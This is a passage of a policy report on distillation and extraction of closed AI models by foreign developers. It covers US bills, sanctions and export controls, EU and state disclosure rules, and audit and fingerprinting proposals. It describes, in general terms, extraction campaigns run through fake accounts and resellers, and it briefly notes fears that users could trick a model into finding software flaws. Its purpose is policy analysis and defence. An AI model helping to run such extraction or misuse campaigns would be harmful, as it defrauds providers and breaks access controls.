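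A judgment on any of these claims is hard to collect when the defendant is in China. A US court can rule against a company that does not appear, but Chinese courts only occasionally enforce American judgments. If the company has no property in the United States, the provider may win and collect nothing. This is one reason providers have turned to the government.

### NSTM-4 and the diplomatic exchanges

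On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, the memorandum in which Michael Kratsios accused foreign companies of industrial-scale distillation. According to Just Security, it commits federal agencies to tell American developers about foreign campaigns and the people behind them, help companies coordinate their defences, and develop best practices with industry. Agencies will also "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable".

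The memorandum imposes no penalties and, as Defense One noted, names no companies. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, the memorandum also recognises that distillation has legitimate uses, including the development of open-weight models.

The State Department was more specific, reportedly telling American diplomats on 24 April to warn foreign governments about alleged extraction by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also reportedly sent a formal message to Beijing. At the talks in Chengdu in July, China reportedly took the position that distillation is normal but that it might act against real theft. That leaves room for a narrow agreement. Paying with stolen cards is a crime in both countries, so the two governments could cooperate against resellers that do it without agreeing on whether distillation is wrong.

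### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, with an amendment that moved the State Department's duties to the Commerce Department. The bill then needed to pass the full House and the Senate, and Just Security thought Congress might add it to the annual defence authorisation bill. In June, CNAS was still urging Congress to enact it.

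The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- it gets round access controls, identity checks or regional limits
- it uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- it breaks terms that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs

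The bill allows officials to infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing, their concentration on particular skills, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used much the same evidence against MiniMax. Officials would have to prove access and purpose, but they would not need to see the accused company's training data or prove that it used or gained from the outputs.

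Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to identify the foreign entities that had carried out such attacks and the resellers that had supplied them with accounts. A report to Congress would be due 30 days later, with annual updates for three years. The report would be unclassified but could have a classified annex. The government would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those it found to have conducted or directed attacks in the past year.

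Attackers and resellers could be added to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send certain American goods, software or technology without a licence. A committee of officials from several departments would have to vote on each addition. The president could also impose blocking sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but would not have to. These sanctions freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it.

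As introduced, the bill requires an Entity List vote only on attacks that take place after the first assessment is complete. Since the assessment is due after 180 days and the vote after 210, the committee might have only a month of new conduct to consider. The campaigns reported in 2026 could be grounds for blocking sanctions but would not trigger the vote.

Although the bill focuses on China, the definition covers any foreign person or company that attempts such an attack on an American model, so it could apply to a French start-up that broke OpenAI's terms. It does not cover an American company that did the same thing, or anyone who distilled a closed Chinese model.

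### What the Entity List can and cannot stop

By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the case against DeepSeek concerned its alleged support for China's military and intelligence services, not distillation. By mid-October the United States had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

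A listing might not have cut DeepSeek off from American models. The Commerce Department controls "items", meaning goods, software and technology, and according to CNAS it does not currently count cloud computing or answers from an API as controlled items. A listing would still make American companies more cautious about a customer.

Z.ai is a partial test of whether putting a company on the Entity List prevents it from distilling competitors' models. The Commerce Department listed the company, then better known as Zhipu, in January 2025 over its alleged role in military modernisation. According to the September advisory, Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. If the advisory is right, the listing did not prevent Z.ai from distilling the model.

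MLex has reported sanctions on the company of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, over stolen trade secrets. This is a weak precedent for sanctioning distillation, because a jury had already convicted Ding of stealing specific documents.

### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created the first export control on model weights, under the classification 4E091, as BIS explains in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose weights had not been published. Exporters would have needed a licence to send those weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from the United States and some allied countries.

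That threshold was about ten times the computation used to pretrain the larger DeepSeek-V4. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use, so the pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations.

The control never had any practical effect. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The weights classification stayed in the regulations until a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). There is now no export classification specifically for model weights.

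The government can still restrict a particular model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off access even for some of its own employees. The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that officials feared users could trick Fable into finding software flaws for cyberattacks. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), an analysis by a former government lawyer published on Just Security, describes the controls as "unprecedented".

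The order had nothing to do with distillation, but it is relevant to an argument about it from Randy Xia of Moonshot, who said that Fable came out only on 1 July, two weeks before Kimi K3. Customers must have had access to Fable before 12 June for the order to cut them off, so Moonshot could have had more than two weeks to collect Fable's answers.

Even a strict export control on weights would not stop distillation, because it would apply only when somebody sent the weights to another country or gave a foreigner a copy. When a customer in Shanghai queries Claude, the weights stay in the data centre and only text leaves. A control on outputs would have to distinguish the few answers that a competitor wants for training from billions of ordinary ones, even though an identical answer could belong to either group.

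### Controls on remote access

Congress could instead control access to the computers that run the models. CNAS supports the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), which it says would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled hardware, including through a model's API. BIS could then require a licence before an American provider answered queries from a listed company. The provider would still have to identify listed companies that use its models through a reseller's accounts.

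The November rule deals with a different kind of remote access, in which Chinese companies use data centres abroad to rent the most advanced American chips, which they cannot freely import. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to a data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

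The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model took 1,024 H100s.

This makes it harder for Chinese developers to train large models, but it does not stop them from collecting answers from competitors' models, and training a model to imitate them takes little computing power.

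The rule also requires no proof of distillation, because it depends on where a company is headquartered. This makes it simpler to enforce than a list of offenders, but a developer that has never queried an American model faces the same limits as one that ran thousands of fake accounts.

Early reports suggest that chip rules and providers' defences are both slowing some Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the companies' plans. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. One person said that better defences against distillation had contributed to the delay, and that the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas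 computing.

If the account of Z.ai is accurate, it is evidence that Z.ai benefited from distillation, since losing access would not otherwise have delayed the company. But the account comes from one anonymous person, and large models are often late for other reasons.

### Three plans for sanctions

CNAS, IAPS and Just Security all support the House bill and want the government to go further, but they disagree about where to start.

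| | First targets | Main legal tools | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Resellers and foreign routing services | Entity List, blocking sanctions, police cooperation | Blocking sanctions on AI developers |
| Just Security | The AI developers themselves | Entity List | Wider sanctions, then measures against resellers |
| IAPS | Developers and those who help them | Entity List, a 2022 law on trade secret theft | A ban on federal use of their models |

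CNAS proposes starting with resellers because campaigns depend on them. The State Department would press authorities in places where resellers operate, such as Hong Kong and Singapore, and the Treasury would warn banks about payments to resellers. CNAS also wants the president to declare a national emergency under IEEPA and bar American companies from providing AI services to named developers. Blocking sanctions, which are harsher, would follow only if the developers continued.

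CNAS is inconsistent about what such an order could do. It first describes the order as overcoming the Entity List's limits, but later writes that without the Remote Access Security Act even IEEPA designations "could not fully prohibit" American companies from answering the developers' queries. The order may also face a legal obstacle that CNAS does not discuss. IEEPA bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials", and in 2020 courts relied partly on that exception to block restrictions on TikTok. It is unsettled whether the exception covers a model's answers.

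Just Security would start with the Chinese developers because they gain a great deal from the campaigns and lose very little. It defends the bill's use of "may" in the sanctions provision, since a president who can delay or withdraw a penalty can use it to bargain. A developer that closed its false accounts and made commitments that outsiders could verify might avoid sanctions. Verifying such commitments would probably require access to the developer's training data.

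IAPS emphasises chips more. It criticised NSTM-4 for ignoring the connection between distillation and advanced semiconductors, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The November rule has since addressed the rented chips. IAPS also wants Congress to declare that any company found to have carried out a model extraction attack has engaged in activity connected to significant trade secret theft. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions on foreigners who steal trade secrets, could then apply.

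That amendment would remove the main weakness in a trade secret claim, because the government would no longer need to identify the secret or explain how ordinary answers revealed it. A company could face penalties for trade secret theft for conduct that a court might have found to be only a breach of contract.

### The case against sanctions

Just Security acknowledges that the debate has so far relied on disclosures by the targeted companies, which are also the accusers, and that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular developer. It sees the bill's assessments as a way to fill that gap. CNAS agrees that the gain from distillation is hard to measure, since retraining a leading model without the distilled data would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but it concludes that policymakers "cannot wait for complete information to act".

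CNAS argues in part that well-run companies would not distil on this scale unless they benefited. The scale shows that they expected some benefit, but perhaps not a large one, because the answers are cheap. At 2025 list prices, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report might have cost between $500,000 and $6 million, depending on their length. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could reasonably risk that much for a small improvement.

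CNAS also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that those exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. It says that each company's share would exceed DeepSeek-R1's entire set of worked examples, about 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude". This holds for MiniMax but not for DeepSeek, because the three campaigns differed greatly in size. Lambert's range implies about 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens. A government imposing sanctions would therefore have to make the case against each company separately.

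Sanctions could also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all host open-weight models from Chinese developers, and many American companies have built products on them under permissive licences. Just Security warns that a listing would require cloud companies and model platforms to screen their customers and partners more closely. Blocking sanctions would affect payments, hosting and licensing, and raise hard questions for companies already using the models. Just Security recommends licences and transition periods to limit the disruption.

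The bill could also cover researchers, because it sets no minimum scale. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation includes the words "at scale" to exclude minor violations. Under the bill, the Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that trained a Qwen model on about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 might qualify as an attacker if it broke OpenAI's terms, even though it published what it did. Other researchers might then stop saying which models they used, and outsiders would lose some of their best evidence about distillation.

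China could also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in September. It has not said what they would be, but a 2021 law allows the government to freeze the property of people and organisations that help carry out foreign sanctions. Chinese companies can also sue those that comply with such sanctions. An American cloud company with business in China might therefore have to break one country's law to obey the other's. The White House decided in June not to list DeepSeek, which suggests that it takes the risk of a wider dispute seriously.

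Supporters reply that doing nothing also does harm. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that distillation lets China get round chip controls by copying closed models instead of training its own. CNAS adds that Chinese developers can learn from each other's open models, so one company's gains spread to the rest. But if the gains have already spread through published weights, sanctions on the company that collected the answers come too late to contain them.

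### How much proof a sanctions list needs

The legal standard for adding an organisation to the Entity List is low. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted or may act against American national security or foreign policy interests. They often rely on secret intelligence, and courts have little power to review their decisions. Other lists are easier to challenge. In 2021 a US judge suspended the Pentagon's designation of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company because the evidence was weak.

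A listing can meet the legal standard and still be wrong. A positive test is much more likely to be right when other evidence already points to the company.

The table compares the method of Rawat and colleagues, using its error rates for unfamiliar teachers, with a hypothetical better test that detects 90% of distilled models and wrongly flags 10% of others. It shows how likely a positive result is to be correct when officials start with weak or strong evidence from other sources, and how many of 20 companies that tested positive would be wrongly listed.

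| Probability before the test | Test | Probability after a positive test | Wrong names expected among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Rawat and colleagues | 39% | 12 |
| 20% | Hypothetical better test | 69% | 6 |
| 80% | Rawat and colleagues | 91% | 2 |
| 80% | Hypothetical better test | 97% | Fewer than 1 |

A test of the finished model is therefore far too weak to justify a listing by itself, but it can add useful support when account records already point strongly to a company. The providers have not published error rates for the methods they use to link accounts to companies, so nobody outside them knows how reliable those records are, and the 80% in the table is an assumption.

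The bill would require the government to examine the strengths and weaknesses of different detection methods. This would be most useful if officials measured error rates, for example by giving investigators a mix of real campaigns and ordinary heavy users and counting how often they confused the two. The bill would also forbid officials to publish a provider's confidential information without its permission. A company could therefore be put on the public list without seeing the evidence, and the section that creates the list provides no way to contest a listing. An independent examiner with access to the account records could check the attribution without making the records public.

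The proof required could also depend on the penalty. A provider can reasonably close an account on suspicion, because the customer can appeal and the provider can reopen it within days. A ban on providing AI services to a named developer needs good evidence that the developer was behind the false accounts, but not that it trained on the answers. The ban only withdraws access that the developer was not entitled to. Blocking sanctions can cut a company off from banks, customers and suppliers around the world. If the government imposes them on the grounds that the company used the outputs of American models to build its own, it should have evidence that the company used the outputs as well as obtained them, such as training files, purchase records or testimony from someone who worked on the model.

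## What developers must disclose about a model's origins

Officials would depend less on secret evidence if developers had to say publicly what they built their models from. The European Union and California now require some of this disclosure. Other rules in the EU, California and New York deal with protecting weights. None of these rules is mainly intended to expose copying between companies.

### What a full account would contain

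In a full account, a developer would name the exact version of the base model, if there was one. It would also name every other model whose outputs it used, and state what each one supplied (answers, reasoning, grades or new problems), roughly how much, and whether the outputs came from the developer's own queries, a vendor or a public dataset. Finally, it would credit any code and designs from elsewhere.

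The s1 team disclosed most of this information, naming Qwen as the base model, Gemini as the teacher model and Claude as a model used to help choose questions. Naming only the base model would have been accurate but would have left out the use of Google's and Anthropic's models.

Large developers usually disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", but it could still have been trained on another model's outputs. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reports that Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists "AI-generated synthetic data" without naming the model that generated it, which could be an earlier Gemini or a competitor's model.

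DeepSeek and Moonshot explain more about their methods. DeepSeek's report on V4 identifies V4's teachers as the company's own specialist models. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, says DeepSeek filtered automatically generated text out of its web data. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 credits DeepSeek for the architecture and names an earlier Moonshot model, K1.5, as one source of training answers.

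DeepSeek's statements about V3 show why a disclosure rule has to define its terms. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying it trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books, "without incorporating any synthetic data". The company has acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. Both statements can be true if "synthetic data" means only data DeepSeek generated on purpose.

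### The rules compared

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must disclose | Who enforces it | Would it reveal copying from a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, even for free | To the public: base model, main data sources, and models that generated synthetic data | EU AI Office, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the developer queried the rival's model itself and answers honestly |
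| EU code of practice, security part | Providers of the most powerful models, if they sign it | To the AI Office: security measures and serious breaches | EU AI Office | Only thefts that the victim has noticed |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | To the public: a summary of datasets, and whether the developer used synthetic data | The law names nobody | No, because the developer need not name the teacher |
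| California SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | To the public: how they secure unreleased weights. To the state: certain serious incidents | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Hardly ever |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53, plus a filing about who owns the company | Attorney general and a new state office, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Hardly ever |

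### The EU's questions about other models

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers fill in. In the "model dependencies" field, they list any general-purpose model already on the EU market that the new model modifies. Another section covers synthetic data that the developer made to train directly on another model's outputs, including by distillation. The developer must name the model that produced the data if it is on the market, and describe it otherwise. The Commission gives competition as one of its reasons, since companies may want to know how others have used their models.

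If the s1 team had to fill in this form, it would name Qwen as the base model and Gemini as the source of synthetic data. It could probably leave out Claude, because the section excludes models that only clean or enrich data.

A developer can also answer truthfully without naming a rival whose outputs it got indirectly. It has to name a public dataset only if the dataset makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type it used. For a developer that used 5 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 150 billion tokens. OpenThoughts-114k, the public collection of R1's reasoning, holds perhaps 0.7 billion, at about 6,100 for each of its 114,000 examples. The developer would only have to describe datasets below the threshold, including this one, in general terms.

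Conversations bought from a reseller probably count as private datasets, unless the reseller generated them on the developer's behalf. The developer must name a private dataset only if the dataset's identity is already public. A company that bought transcripts of other people's chats with Claude might therefore disclose only that it used machine-generated conversations in English and Chinese.

The form is little help in working out how much a developer gained. It requires only one quantity, the total amount of data of each type, reported as one of three bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

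The rule applies to models released since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and order corrections, but the Commission's notice says its supervision will not cover whether specific content went into a model.

Many providers have not complied fully. By early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, listed 80 published summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. It gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gave DeepSeek-V4's a D+ for both. The highest grades mostly went to small developers of open models.

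The lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) that answers about synthetic data were often ambiguous, even though the form has fields for them. At that point it had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. The tracker now also lists summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, but none from Moonshot or Alibaba. Each provider publishes its own summary, and Maynard, who has collected them, notes that there is no official register.

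### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a part on safety and security for models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. Providers that sign it commit to protecting unreleased weights and to defining which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop. They also commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning of it.

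Under the code, a breach can be reportable even if it injured no one. But the reports come from the victim, who may not know who took the weights, and they go to officials in confidence. A company that received stolen weights would be unlikely to report itself.

### California's law on training data

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including those that a developer made by substantially modifying someone else's. The original text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve kinds of information that developers must post on their websites. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) shows that a 2025 amendment kept all twelve. The twelfth is whether the developer used "synthetic data generation". A developer that collected 13 million answers from Claude could give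 the same "yes" as one that paraphrased its own documents.

The first item could reveal more. It covers "the sources or owners of the datasets", so a developer that trained on purchased conversations might have to name the vendor. But the law requires only a high-level summary and includes no penalty.

xAI sued California in December 2025 to block the law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The state would not promise to leave xAI alone, which gave the company grounds to sue, PPC Land reported. But the court found xAI's claim that the law took its trade secrets too abstract. On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He did not rule that it was constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker pointed out. The case went to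 a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in July supporting greater transparency (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

### State laws on protecting weights

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish their cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights, but allow redactions to protect trade secrets and security. Neither law requires developers to name the base model or teacher model they used.

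Many models that competitors build by copying would also fall below the laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as the pretraining of DeepSeek-V4 did.

California and New York both require developers to report a "critical safety incident". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), stealing a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same wording. If Birch stole Alder's weights and used them to sell a coding assistant, Alder would normally have nothing to report to either state. If the theft led to injury or death, Alder would have to report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

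New York will also require large developers to file a list of their owners, including anyone with 5% or more of a private company. The list could show that one developer owned part of another, but not that either had copied a model. The state's new office may add reporting requirements by regulation if they would improve safety and transparency, so it might be able to require developers to disclose a model's origins without a new law. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

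### Attribution in licences

A licence can require a developer to credit its base model even where no law does, but the duty often applies only if the developer distributes the new model. Apache-2.0 and the standard MIT licence require anyone who passes on a copy to keep the original notices, so the requirement doesn't apply to a company that only runs a modified model on its own servers. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also covers distillation, because anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to train a model and then distributes that model must put "Llama" at the start of its name.

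Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 covers products as well as copies of the model. It is an MIT licence with an added condition that any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5", according to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*. In Moonshot's earlier licence for Kimi K2, the revenue figure was per month.

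In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, launched a coding model called Composer 2. In its marketing, Cursor described further training of a base model but did not name that model's developer. Users soon found references to Moonshot's Kimi. BestHub reports that Moonshot staff then tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, found it identical to Kimi's, and publicly questioned whether Cursor was following the licence. The match only suggests that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, because anyone can copy a published tokenizer.

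Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Its vice-president Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement on 20 March, quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks, under "an authorized commercial partnership". The Moonshot employees who had questioned Cursor apparently did not know about the arrangement.

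Cursor said in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, which suggests that it exceeded the licence's threshold. BestHub argues that Cursor must have done so because investors valued it at $29.3 billion, but this is weaker evidence because a valuation is not revenue. Even if Cursor did exceed the threshold, the partnership may have replaced the public licence with private terms that required no display. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May, it named Kimi K2.5 as the base in its announcement. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, still described the question of attribution as unresolved.

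The EU rule might have required the disclosure from the start. Under Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's computation. By Robinson's figure, Cursor used about three times as much computation on its modification as Moonshot had used on the original. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and is available in the EU, Cursor should have named Kimi K2.5 in a public summary. AIAL's lists of published and missing summaries include no model from Cursor.

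### Declared lineage and registered fingerprints

A complete declaration of lineage would close the gaps in the EU form by listing every teacher model, including those whose outputs the developer got through a vendor or a public dataset. Hugging Face already has a voluntary version for base models, which lets uploaders name a model's parent and say whether the new model is a fine-tune, a merge or a quantised copy.

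Outsiders can check a claim about a base model fairly well if both sets of weights are public, but they can seldom check a claim about teacher models. A developer that broke a rival's terms also has good reason to lie, because an honest answer would be evidence against it. Fines may not deter it. Under the EU rule, a company with a turnover of €1 billion would face a fine of at most €30 million. If it thought the AI Office had a 5% chance of proving that it had left out a teacher model, the expected fine would be at most €1.5 million, which is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

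A declaration can still matter later, because someone inside the company has to write it. Suppose Birch declares that it used no outside teacher model, and a former employee then produces the file containing 50,000 of Alder's answers. The regulator can penalise Birch for the false statement without deciding whether Alder's terms were enforceable or how much Birch gained.

In 2023 Boyi Zeng and colleagues proposed that developers publish a fingerprint of each model, calculated from its weights and shown as a picture of a dog. Models with the same base produce similar pictures, and the picture does not reveal the weights. A public register could collect these fingerprints and record when each one arrived, which would help identify copied weights.

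Registration dates would help show which of two matching models came first, although a thief could register stolen weights before their owner did. Developers could guard against this by registering a hash of the weights at regular intervals during training, since a thief who had only the finished model could not produce the earlier versions. Fingerprints made of questions and expected answers would have to stay secret so that copiers could not prepare for them. Such a register would not detect distillation.

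### Trade secrets and confidential audits

Disclosure can also help competitors directly. xAI argues that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A list of the best websites or a description of the data mixture could save a competitor months of experiments. To limit this, the EU form requires little detail about licensed data and nothing about the exact mixture. It also requires a list of the most used website domains, but AIAL found in August that no provider had published one.

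The objection is weaker for the names of base models and teacher models. A competitor learns much less from knowing that a company trained on GPT-4o's answers than from seeing the prompts, the selection method and the results. But an investigator would need those same details to establish whether a company used another developer's model and gained from it, so publishing names alone would not settle many disputes.

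A confidential audit could examine the details without publishing them. An independent auditor would receive Alder's records of the answers it sent to suspicious accounts, along with Birch's training data and purchase records. Neither company would see the other's files. The auditor would search for matches and publish only whether there were any and roughly how many.

The auditor would also need to know that Birch had handed over all its data. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check this, called proof of training data. The developer saves copies of the weights during training and commits in advance to the random choices that determine the order of the data. The auditor then repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of training. If Birch has left out some of the data used in one of those stretches, the auditor's weights will not match the ones Birch saved.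 The auditor can also test whether each saved copy is unusually good at predicting the data it was supposedly just trained on, as models tend to be for a short time after seeing data.

Repeating part of a model's training can be cheap. Post-training the Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 221,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, repeating 1% of that would cost about $4,400. Repeating all of it without the answers from a rival's model in the training data, to measure what they contributed, would cost about $440,000. Repeating the training of a leading commercial model would cost far more.

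Audits also have limits. They depend on records that a developer saves during training, so they cannot reconstruct the origins of an old model if those records were not kept. If Birch had its own model rewrite Alder's answers before training, a search for matching text might miss them. The auditor would also hold several companies' secrets, which would make it an attractive target for spies. A Chinese developer is unlikely to open its files to an auditor that the US government has chosen.

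The EU may be able to require something similar. The AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it when the provider's information is insufficient. This power is meant for checking compliance with the Act, not for settling disputes between companies, but an incomplete training summary would be a compliance issue. In New York, early drafts of the RAISE Act required third-party audits, but the final law omits them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

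### Reporting thefts and leaks

New York's legislature also passed a much broader duty to report stolen weights before the governor negotiated changes. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required large developers to report within 72 hours any theft, accidental release or unauthorised access involving a frontier model's weights that was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been injured. Reportable incidents also included "unauthorized use of a frontier model", which might have covered some distillation campaigns run through false accounts.

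That version also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its final training run cost more than $5 million. But it applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, so it would not have covered a company that had made only one cheap copy. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed the amendment that replaced this text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

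A broader reporting duty would help officials estimate how often weights leak, without forcing companies to tell their customers. It would not reveal undetected thefts, and it might discourage companies from looking for them. California will publish anonymised totals of reported incidents each year from 2027. Because the state counts a theft only if somebody is hurt, a total of zero would not show that no weights had been stolen.
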